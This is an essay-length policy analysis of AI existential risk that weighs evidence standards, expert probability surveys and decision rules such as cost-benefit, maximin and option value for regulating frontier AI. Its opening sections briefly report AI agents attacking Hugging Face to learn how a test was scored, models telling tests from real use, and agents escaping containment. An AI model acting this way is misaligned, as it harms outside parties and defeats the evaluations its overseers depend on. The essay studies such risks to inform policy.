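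Thorstad disputes the step about seeking power. Power would help an agent achieve almost any goal, but it doesn't follow that the agent will seek it, let alone seek it until humanity has none. Money would help Thorstad too, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He offers a test of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as evidence that AI models can weigh competing aims in the same way. He told it to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons.

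A model's answers in conversation are weak evidence of what it will do during a long task. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to find out how a test was scored. This suggests that AI agents will sometimes take what they need at other people's expense, but it doesn't show that they would try to disempower humanity, which is the claim Thorstad considers unproven.

Only some claims about loss of control are testable. Researchers can check whether an agent escapes from a closed environment or resists being switched off, but they can't check a prediction that AI will behave perfectly until the day it is able to seize power, because good behaviour before that day would fit both the prediction and its opposite. Even the testable claims are becoming harder to check. Bengio and colleagues found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a good test result is weaker evidence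 than it once was.

### Why sceptics distrust the probabilities

Governments can't act on every imaginable danger, and one way to choose among dangers is by how probable they are. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that the probabilities people give for extinction from AI are guesses. The two computer scientists, who later wrote the essay on AI as a normal technology, consider three ways a forecaster could justify such a probability to a sceptic.

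One way to estimate a risk is to count how often similar events have happened. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Extinction from AI has no reference class. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

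A forecaster could also rely on theory. Nobody has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin the world's harvests. Theory works here because asteroid impacts are purely physical, whereas the danger from AI depends on what people invent and how governments respond.

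If nothing else supports an estimate of extinction risk, the forecaster's good track record might, but skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction. Skill at forecasting rare events is also almost impossible to measure. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of everything, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. When the true odds are one in a million, this forecaster overstates the risk by a factor of ten thousand. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that reliably showing the other forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

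They conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development based on these numbers. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state must be able to justify limits on people's freedom, and it can't do so with beliefs that reasonable people may reject. They recommend policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible.

The argument about track records also applies to forecasters who put the risk far too low. They will keep a good score for as long as the disaster doesn't happen, and after an extinction nobody would be left to correct it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but a reader commenting below the essay questions how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. The two do have reasons, such as the danger of relying on a few companies' models, but these rest on judgement, just as the forecasts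 do.

Their case is most persuasive against an expensive law justified mainly by a number like 10%, and it matters much less for a law that can be justified without one.

### Bold claims in academic papers

Even if the numbers are weak, the arguments behind them might still be good. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for good arguments in peer-reviewed research. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024, found 188 different publications on AI and existential risk, and kept 81 that dealt mainly with the subject. At least two of the three read each paper.

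They found many bold claims with thin support. A considerable share of the papers linked loss of control to AI becoming conscious or self-aware, and tended to assume this would happen instead of showing how. Papers often estimated probabilities and dates, and one argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Hardly any discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, politics and the companies that own the infrastructure.

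Bareis and colleagues also take up the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's complaint that speculative ethics involves a "radical foreshortening of the conditional". For example, a writer starts with "if AI escapes human control, we will need emergency powers". A few pages later, without giving any evidence, the writer has changed the "if" to "when", and the emergency powers seem necessary today.

The review's warning about academic papers is fair, but it is a poor guide to the technical evidence. The databases it searched leave out preprints and company reports, where many experiments on AI behaviour appear, and the search took place almost two years before the incidents of 2026. The review acknowledges that its method doesn't capture every scientific view. A bad argument for a danger also doesn't show that the danger is small. For example, a paper that ignores the supply of chips may be badly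 wrong about when powerful AI will arrive but right that it would be hard to control.

Lawmakers can avoid Nordmann's slide by making legal duties conditional. For example, a law could require safeguards only if tests show that a model can help make a biological weapon. Such a law doesn't assume that any model will have this ability, and if none does, the safeguards never become compulsory.

### The worse the outcome, the lower the bar

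In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, "the more improbable it needs to be, before we can safely ignore it".

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the NASA supplier Thiokol, warned his managers that seals in the booster rockets could fail and kill people. Six months later, on the night before a launch in freezing weather, Boisjoly and his colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The shuttle exploded on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. NASA's managers had said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000 launches, while its engineers estimated the real rate at about one in 100.

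Price thinks the journal *Nature* made a similar mistake in its 2023 editorial against talk of an AI doomsday. He takes no side on how large the risk is. He argues that the editors couldn't have had the expertise to dismiss it with the certainty that such high stakes demand, especially when leading AI scientists were raising the alarm. The editorial also questioned those scientists' motives, and Price regards contempt for the messenger as a danger sign in any organisation. He adds that a community worried about both present and future risks would manage them better than two rival camps.

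*Challenger* is an easier case than AI because NASA could have waited for a warmer day and lost little, whereas a long halt to AI development could mean giving up a great deal. Price doesn't discuss this difference. The example is a good argument for taking precautions that sacrifice little when engineers predict a disaster, but it is not much help in judging precautions that sacrifice a lot.

Price also uses a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas, which addresses this problem better than he seems to notice. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. But emergency rooms accept false alarms only when deciding whom to test. Doctors will check the heart of almost anyone with chest pain, but they need much better evidence before they operate.

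### Pascal's mugging

If the probability needed to justify a law keeps falling as the stakes rise, someone can justify any law by inventing high enough stakes. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a million people in return. You are almost certain this is a lie, so the stranger offers to save a trillion, and can keep raising the number faster than your doubts grow. If you simply multiply the probability by the number of lives, you will eventually hand over your wallet.

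Price answers that we should rely on the expertise of whoever raises the concern, which rules out the stranger. Price also argues that the problem doesn't arise because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This second answer depends on the estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor consider baseless.

A safer answer is to limit the stakes to the eight billion people alive today. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction then amounts to eight expected deaths, which can't justify anything drastic, while a 1% chance amounts to 80 million. This limit prevents anyone from winning the argument by adding trillions of future people, but it doesn't settle the disagreement about AI, which is about whether the chance is closer to 1% or to one in a billion.

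### What experts estimate

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe vary with who is asked and how "catastrophe" is defined. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of late 2022 the most careful attempt at such estimates when they wrote. It brought together AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events such as elections and wars. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

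The newest large study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who took part, 214 completed every round.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
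|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3%; the middle half ranged from 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | The same | Median 0.38%; three-quarters said 1% or less |
| 2,778 AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 | Extinction or something similarly permanent and severe | Median 5% on most versions of the question |
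| Delphi panel, 2025 | Catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities by September 2030 | Average 21.5% |

The Delphi figure is much higher partly because it counts much smaller harms as catastrophic. For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. The panel gave false or misleading information a 12.8% chance of reaching that level within five years. Presumably few of the experts expected chatbot errors to kill a million people, so many were probably thinking of financial or political harm.

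California's frontier law covers disasters far smaller than the panel's catastrophes. An AI-aided attack that killed 10,000 people would count only as "severe" in the study, but its death toll would be 200 times California's threshold of 50 casualties.

Saeri and colleagues asked their expert panel about two futures. If organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", the figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and for AI that pursues unwanted goals from about 17% to 9%. No risk fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues left the experts to imagine what those efforts would be and didn't ask them which measures would work.

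The panel may also have been unusually worried. Some members nominated themselves, and each expert rated only the risks in their own field, which they may have chosen because it alarmed them. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues warn that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled forecasters do. They still argue that many official frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That conclusion would follow if the 10% were a measured frequency, but they describe their figures as summaries of belief.

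A legislator can reasonably conclude from these surveys that concern about catastrophe isn't confined to a fringe. Even if the panel exaggerated the chance of dangerous capabilities tenfold, it would still be about 2% in five years, which is easily high enough to justify finding out more. But nobody knows whether ten is the right correction. The surveys also don't measure how much a particular law would reduce the risk, and a decision to ban something depends heavily on that.

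### The evidence dilemma

The evidence dilemma arises because better evidence may not arrive in time. If it were sure to, waiting for it would be sensible. Bengio and colleagues point out that the dilemma is worst where scientists understand least.

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why evidence is slow to arrive. Tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep what they know secret. For loss of control, researchers can't yet say how capable a model would have to be before governments should require precautions. Even with an agreed limit, they might not notice when a model crossed it, because several abilities can combine unexpectedly.

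The dilemma has led to a dispute about "evidence-based AI policy". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept the use of evidence but object to demanding so much of it that governments never act. They cite an article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors say risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments pursue "highly committal policy". Governor Gavin Newsom appealed to a similar idea when he vetoed California's SB 1047.

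Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is biased towards harms that are familiar, easy to measure and not embarrassing to companies. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A long run without accidents can also mislead people, as with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew.

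They also compare calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's tactics. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". They add that the article didn't disclose the company ties of five of its 17 authors. Those ties are a reason for caution, though the article also called for incident reporting and monitoring, which would create work for AI companies.

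The tobacco comparison fits present harms better than extinction. By 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the industry was denying it. No such evidence exists that AI will escape human control. But opponents of laws against AI discrimination also ask for more proof. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at Stanford University, who said there "really hasn't been massive evidence" of AI discrimination. People who want protection from biased software therefore have reason to worry about a very high standard of proof, since opponents can use it against them.

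Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban but is a reason to introduce process regulation now, because process regulation produces the missing information. They list 15 such measures, including a register of frontier models, risk assessments by outsiders, reports on how people use a model after its release, and records of how to shut it down. In February 2025, Britain, Canada and the United States had fully adopted only one of the 15, a public institute for studying AI.

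Opponents can reply that paperwork adds up and that disclosure is the first step towards heavier rules. Casper and colleagues answer that heavier rules would follow only if the information persuaded lawmakers that they were needed. This is a good but partial answer, because some of the 15 measures would burden companies more than a nutrition label does. One would let courts compare a company's safety records with those of its competitors, which could make the company much easier to sue.

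The dispute has narrowed since then. By summer 2025, prominent supporters of evidence-based policy were themselves asking governments to make large AI companies disclose more about their safety practices.

### Enough evidence to investigate, enough to prohibit

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI, while Price puts it on people who want to dismiss the danger. Both can be right, because they are thinking of different decisions. A reasonable suspicion of danger can justify a government's demand for information, but a ban on a technology requires stronger evidence.

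The lower threshold, for investigating a risk and requiring disclosure, does not depend on an agreed probability of extinction, but it still excludes some claims. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how we should treat a bare prediction that aliens will land within ten years. That prediction fails because nobody can explain why it should happen or what a government could usefully measure. Loss of control passes because people concerned about it can describe how it would happen, many experts take it seriously, and developers hold records that would help others to judge it. AI-aided biological attack passes even more easily. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, asks policymakers for "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" from frontier developers.

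Prohibition needs more evidence, and evidence of a different kind. Lawmakers should have good reason to believe that the activity they want to ban causes the danger, that a narrower rule wouldn't be enough, and that the ban would work in practice. Agreement on the probability of disaster would help, but it isn't essential. When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, nobody knew the odds of nuclear war, but scientists had measured the fallout from the tests.

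Many rules, such as a duty to keep dangerous tests off the internet, fall between these two thresholds. The incidents of 2026 are direct evidence for that duty but much weaker evidence for a ban, because better containment might have prevented them.

The higher threshold can't require that the catastrophe has already happened, or it would be useless against irreversible harm. It has to accept warning signs as evidence, such as agents that repeatedly escape from well-designed containment, or trials in which AI helps novices with the hardest steps of making a weapon. A legislature could name such signs in advance and state what would follow from each, which would make it harder to change the standard later. But this works only if someone looks for the signs and reports them. Casper and colleagues note that lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers they find, because an opponent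 could use the documents in court. If a government refuses to require disclosure because the evidence is thin, it may never get the evidence it says it needs for stricter rules.

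## Weighing the costs of regulation against an uncertain catastrophe

A legislator who thinks a risk deserves a law still has to decide how much to give up for it. There are four common rules for making that decision when the probabilities are uncertain:

- compare expected costs with expected benefits
- guard against the worst case
- keep options open until better evidence arrives
- choose a policy that does tolerably under many different assumptions.

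The rules need different information, and they can disagree about the same law.

### Expected costs and benefits

An expected benefit is the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. American agencies compare lives with money using the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to save one life on average. That sum is the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives this figure for a base year of 2025. Agencies estimate the value by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of dying, or by observing what they spend on safety and how much extra risky jobs pay, as Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

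Most of the numbers in the following example are invented. A hypothetical rule requires frontier developers to isolate dangerous tests and report accidents. It costs $1 billion a year, far more than the paperwork alone would cost, to allow for slower research. Its only benefit is a lower yearly chance that AI kills everyone, and the calculation includes only the 340 million people in the United States.

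At $14.2 million each, those lives are worth about $4.8 quadrillion. The rule's benefits therefore cover its cost if it cuts the yearly chance of everyone dying by about 2.1 in 10 million. Each American would be paying about $3 a year to lower their own chance of dying by that amount.

That calculation assumes that the billion dollars would otherwise have produced benefits equivalent to saving one life per $14.2 million. If the money could have prevented present deaths at $2 million each, the rule needs larger benefits to be justified. How much larger depends on the displacement share, the fraction of the money that would otherwise have gone to reducing present harms.

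| What the $1 billion would otherwise have done | Lives given up | Cut in yearly risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Uses worth $14.2 million a life | 70 | 2.1 in 10 million |
| Prevented present deaths at $2 million each | 500 | 15 in 10 million |
| One tenth prevented present deaths, the rest went to the first kind of use | 113 | 3.3 in 10 million |

Complete displacement makes the hurdle seven times higher, but estimates of the risk differ by much more. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median probability of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, which is about 5 in 100,000 a year if spread evenly. The rule would have to remove about 0.4% of that risk to meet the lowest hurdle and 3% to meet the highest. If the true risk were one in 10 million a year, even a rule that removed all of it would not meet the lowest hurdle.

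This method needs a probability of catastrophe, a value for what is at stake and an estimate of how much the rule changes that probability. The last may be the hardest to find, because surveys of experts seldom cover it.

Agencies can also go wrong by ignoring whatever they can't quantify. Farber's *Uncertainty* (2011) gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk.

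Break-even analysis can help when experts agree only on a range. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, imagines a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. Even the lowest figure exceeds the cost, so the decision doesn't depend on the probabilities within the range. By the same reasoning, it would be a mistake to ban a technology that does $500 million of harm and brings at least $600 million of benefits. In the illustration, break-even analysis would settle whether to adopt the rule if everyone agreed that it cut the risk by at least 3 in 10 million and displaced no spending on present harms, but the analysis wouldn't help if the rule might do nothing.

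### What the method supports without future generations

Some philosophers argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss mainly because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't base policy on this argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. Their example is cutting Social Security and medical care to pay for measures such as underground colonies. They argue ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to reduce the risk of catastrophes than governments now do.

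They consider a package of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and address nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They assume that it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the package saves about 181,500 American lives on average.
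2. At $7 million each, the low end of the official range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.
4. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, which leaves $517 billion even if nobody else counts.

The assumptions about money are cautious. The result depends mainly on the assumption that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this figure by asking the reader to imagine 1,000 worlds that fit what we know about our own. They judge it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. If the true reduction were 0.06 points, the package would fail the first test, even with all Americans counted.

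The package also mostly addresses dangers other than AI. By their estimate, AI safety and governance might cost up to $10 billion, and the pandemic measures would be worthwhile even if they only made outbreaks like COVID-19 less likely. The AI spending therefore needs its own justification. Under the same assumptions as the $646 billion calculation, spending $10 billion would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000 over the decade. Anyone who thinks AI poses a serious risk would consider that a small reduction, but this doesn't prove that research or regulation would achieve it.

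The Stanford economist Charles Jones reaches much larger sums in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He assumes that AI development will continue and that society can pay to make it safer. His baseline case has a 1% chance of extinction after ten years. Unlimited spending could halve that risk, and spending equal to one year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. Jones values each life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations.

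| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Each life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people equal in number to today's population also count | 29.5% |

Jones compares these sums with the nearly 4% of GDP that Americans gave up in response to COVID-19, which killed about 0.3% of people.

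The parameter that matters most is how much safety money can buy. In Jones's model, it is worth spending something if, approximately,

*ξ* × *T* × *W* > 1.

Here *ξ* is the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, *T* is the number of years of spending, and *W* is the value of the lives at stake in the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero.

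Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random values for the uncertain parameters. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the runs it was zero. The average depends on the ranges Jones chose, including a risk of extinction between 0% and 2%. When Jones raised the upper limit of that risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones suggested spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on AI safety. It is far from clear that AI safety researchers could use that much money well. The model concerns spending on safety, so it supports a regulation only to the extent that the regulation's costs make AI safer.

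### Trading survival for growth

An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), considers how long society should use a technology that makes everyone richer but might kill them. In its example, each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Jones estimates that the average American values a year of life at about six years' worth of consumption. An extra year of AI therefore brings a gain of 10% and an expected loss of 1% × 6, or 6%, so it is worth the risk.

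As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to further consumption. When a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, the loss equals the gain and they should stop. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value to them, which economists measure as risk aversion.

| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Consumption afterwards | Total chance of extinction |
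|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% higher | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% higher | 2% |

If the yearly chance of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss starts at 12% and society should stop at once in all three cases.

The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also helps people live longer. In a second version of the model, using AI requires taking a one-time risk of killing everyone. With risk aversion of 2 and growth of 10% a year, society should accept a risk of at most about 5%. If AI also halves the death rate, that limit rises to 29%, because a longer life remains valuable however rich people are, while extra consumption, such as a second car, adds little to the lives of people who already have plenty.

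Under this model, opponents of a pause therefore have a better argument when they appeal to medical benefits than when they appeal to wealth. The model also suggests that the poor have more reason than the rich to accept the gamble, because extra consumption benefits them more. But its simplest version leaves out growth without AI, and neither version includes the option of making AI safer before using it. Both omissions make the gamble look more attractive than it would to a government that could require safety measures first.

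### When a rule makes the danger worse

Shulman and Thornley's calculation and Jones's spending model both assume that safety measures lower the risk. A rule on AI development could raise it, for example by moving training to a country with weaker safeguards.

Suppose the $1 billion rule in the illustration cuts the yearly risk by 5 in 10 million by making American developers safer, but also pushes some development abroad. If that shift adds 2 in 10 million to the risk, the rule still lowers the total by 3 in 10 million. If it adds 8 in 10 million, the rule raises the total by 3 in 10 million. The table shows the yearly result after subtracting the rule's cost.

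| People who count | Risk falls by 3 in 10 million | Risk rises by 3 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 340 million Americans | Gain of $0.4 billion | Loss of $2.4 billion |
| 8 billion people worldwide | Gain of $33 billion | Loss of $35 billion |

Counting more people at risk raises both the estimated benefit of a good rule and the estimated harm of a bad one. Higher stakes can justify a rule that reduces the risk only slightly, but never one that increases it. Someone who argues for a law just by pointing to the billions of lives at stake has left out the most important step, which is to show that the law would make those lives safer.

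Often nobody is sure whether a rule would lower the risk of catastrophe or raise it. If there is a 60% chance that the rule lowers the risk by one in a million and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount, the expected reduction is 2 in 10 million. The rule then falls just short of the lowest threshold, even though it would probably help.

Developers are unlikely to relocate to avoid an inexpensive requirement to contain their tests, but relocation could easily determine whether a national pause works. In the Gilson interview, Jones describes a similar problem among companies. Each lab keeps racing because it reasons that slowing down alone would not stop the race, and that it may be safer than its rivals. This is a reason to apply a rule to all the leading developers, in several countries if possible.

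### Guarding against the worst case

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for acting on a possible danger before anyone has proved that it is real. Its strongest form places the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. Part of its appeal, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, is that people have often ignored early warnings and suffered for it.

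In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein rejects the strongest form of the principle as "literally paralyzing", because every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. A ban on AI training might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also prevent a cure for a deadly disease. If no one can prove that either banning or allowing training is safe, the principle forbids both.

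Under maximin, a more exact rule, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein's 2024 essay uses an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A gives you either $100 or a bullet, and option B gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. B looks wise if you know nothing about the probabilities, but A may be better if you know that the chance of a bullet is one in 10 million.

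The rule needs only a list of possible outcomes and a ranking of them from best to worst. But that makes it extremely sensitive to what is on the list, so Gardiner counts only credible threats. Sunstein draws on three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls under which maximin makes sense:

- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, or any estimates are very unreliable.
- The chooser cares little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees.
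- The other options could end in something unacceptable.

The first condition arguably holds for loss of control over AI, and the third certainly does. Whether the second holds depends on the law. Many people would hardly miss $3 a year, but they might care a great deal about the medicines and wealth they would lose under a ban. Sunstein warns against maximin when avoiding the worst case would impose high costs, create new dangers or rule out a "miracle", a small or unknown chance of an enormous benefit.

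Applied literally, maximin also has the strange implication that we should reject the $1 billion rule, however much it reduces the risk of extinction. The rule makes extinction less likely but not impossible, so the worst case with it is that everyone dies after spending $1 billion, which is worse than everyone dying without spending it. For the same reason, maximin rejects a ban that other countries ignore. Only a measure that eliminated the risk of extinction would improve the worst case, and no realistic law can do that.

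People who appeal to maximin usually want to make the worst case less likely. That is sensible, but it relies on probabilities, which maximin ignores. *Maximin*, a 2020 essay by Sunstein, lists four situations in which the rule is attractive. In two of them, the disaster is either fairly likely or so bad that even a small chance matters, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis may recommend the same precaution. In the other two, either nobody can assign probabilities or extremely bad outcomes are more likely than usual.

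Maximin is most useful as a reminder to look for cheap ways to avoid disaster when the probabilities are unknown, but a legislator can't use it to decide whether to spend $1 billion or $100 billion.

### Keeping options open

Evidence about AI will improve, which gives governments a reason to avoid mistakes they can't undo. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of choice in 1974, using the development of natural areas as their example. A government that preserves a forest can still allow a dam later, but if it builds the dam first, it can't restore the forest. Preservation therefore has an additional benefit, often called option value, because the government can use what it learns later. A comparison based only on today's best estimates leaves out this benefit.

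Publishing a model's weights is a similar decision. Suppose there is a 20% chance that criminals can turn the model into a weapon, in which case publication would do $5 billion of net harm. Otherwise, it would bring $2 billion of benefits. Publishing now is worth $0.6 billion on average, so it looks better than never publishing. But if a year of testing would settle whether the model is safe and reduce the benefits by a tenth, waiting is worth $1.44 billion on average, because the developer would publish only if the model proved safe.

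The same reasoning can favour delaying a law. Suppose there is an even chance that the $1 billion rule cuts the yearly risk by 6 in 10 million and an even chance that it does nothing, and that a year of research will show which is true. The table gives the expected net benefit over ten years, without discounting.

| Choice | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Pass a law now that nobody can repeal | $4.5 billion |
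| Wait a year, then pass the law only if it works | $8.5 billion |
| Pass the law now and repeal it after a year if it doesn't work | $9.0 billion |

Waiting is better than passing a permanent law, even though such a law is better than none. A law that legislators can easily repeal is better still, because it also reduces the risk in the first year. This supports expiry dates and scheduled reviews, but they only partly solve the problem because a rule's effects can outlast its repeal.

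The result also depends on the research going ahead without the law. That may not happen if developers would share their evidence only when required to report it.

Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should make major efforts to keep their options open in case AI transforms society. They argue that both optimists and pessimists about such AI should want governments to build the capacity to govern it now. Engineers who understand frontier models are scarce, but a government that already employs them can regulate quickly if the danger proves real and leave developers alone if it doesn't.

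Option value is least helpful when a pause and continued development could both do irreversible harm. A government then has to compare the two losses, which again requires estimating their size and likelihood.

### How fast to adopt a technology that may prove harmful

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to the whole economy. In its model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. If the disaster happens, half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back, and the yearly damage in each is one to five times its output.

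Each year without a disaster slightly lowers the chance that one is coming. On these assumptions, that chance falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Sectors should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do the least damage. On the best path, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 if it grows 1.8 points faster.

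Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that a better technology should spread more slowly because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and that the damage exceeds the benefits. If the damage is smaller than the benefits, faster growth makes faster adoption optimal.

The precise figures also depend heavily on the discount rate, the 4% a year by which the model reduces the value of future gains and losses. The slower version of the technology grows by 2.6% a year, 1.4 points below that rate, and the faster one by 3.8%, 0.2 points below. In the model, a permanent loss is inversely proportional to this gap, so the same initial damage counts seven times as much with the faster technology. The difference between 40 and 60 years should not be taken as a forecast.

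Companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. The government can correct this by taxing use more heavily in more dangerous sectors, or by keeping the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until it has proved fairly safe. Both policies govern use of the technology, which keeps improving in the model whether or not anyone adopts it, so the result gives little direct support to slowing development.

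In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) disputes the assumption that society learns about the danger by waiting. If people discover harms only by using AI, slower adoption also slows learning about them.

Suppose a system brings $1 billion of benefits a year but has a 40% chance of also causing $3 billion of harm a year. On average, the first year of full use loses $0.2 billion. But society learns during that year whether the system is harmful, and can stop using it if it is. There is a 60% chance that the system is safe and brings another $1 billion in the second year, so the two years together gain $0.4 billion on average, without discounting. This makes the system worth trying despite the expected loss in the first year.

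The argument is strongest when adoption is easy to reverse. When it isn't, Gans finds that optimists should slow down, while some pessimists should adopt the system on a limited scale to learn more.

Whether it is better to learn about a harm through use or through testing depends on the harm. Laboratory tests can't show how ten years of AI tutors will affect teenagers, because schools and students will adapt in ways that no test can reproduce. But researchers can test whether an unreleased model can help make a pathogen, and waiting for a real attack to find out would be appalling. So Gans's argument supports trying out many ordinary uses of AI, while catastrophic risks are better studied in contained tests.

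### Policies that do tolerably under many assumptions

Under the last decision rule, analysts list several sets of assumptions, estimate how each policy would do under each set, and look for a policy that seldom does badly. They don't need to agree on how likely each set is.

The next table compares the $1 billion rule with an invented alternative, a pause in frontier training that costs $500 billion a year. If development stays in the country, the rule removes 1% of the risk and the pause removes half. If development moves abroad, the rule raises the risk by 1% and the pause raises it by 10%. The figures are yearly net benefits in billions of dollars, compared with having no law.

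| Yearly chance that everyone dies | Does development move abroad? | $1 billion rule | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost zero | No | −1 | −500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | No | +4 | −259 |
| 1 in 1,000 | No | +47 | +1,914 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Yes | −49 | −983 |

A legislator who wants to avoid losing more than $50 billion a year would reject the pause and could accept the rule. Another common test is to compare each policy with the best choice in each row and pick the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. By that test the pause is best, because its largest shortfall is $983 billion, while having no law or only the $1 billion rule could fall short by more than $1.8 trillion in the third row.

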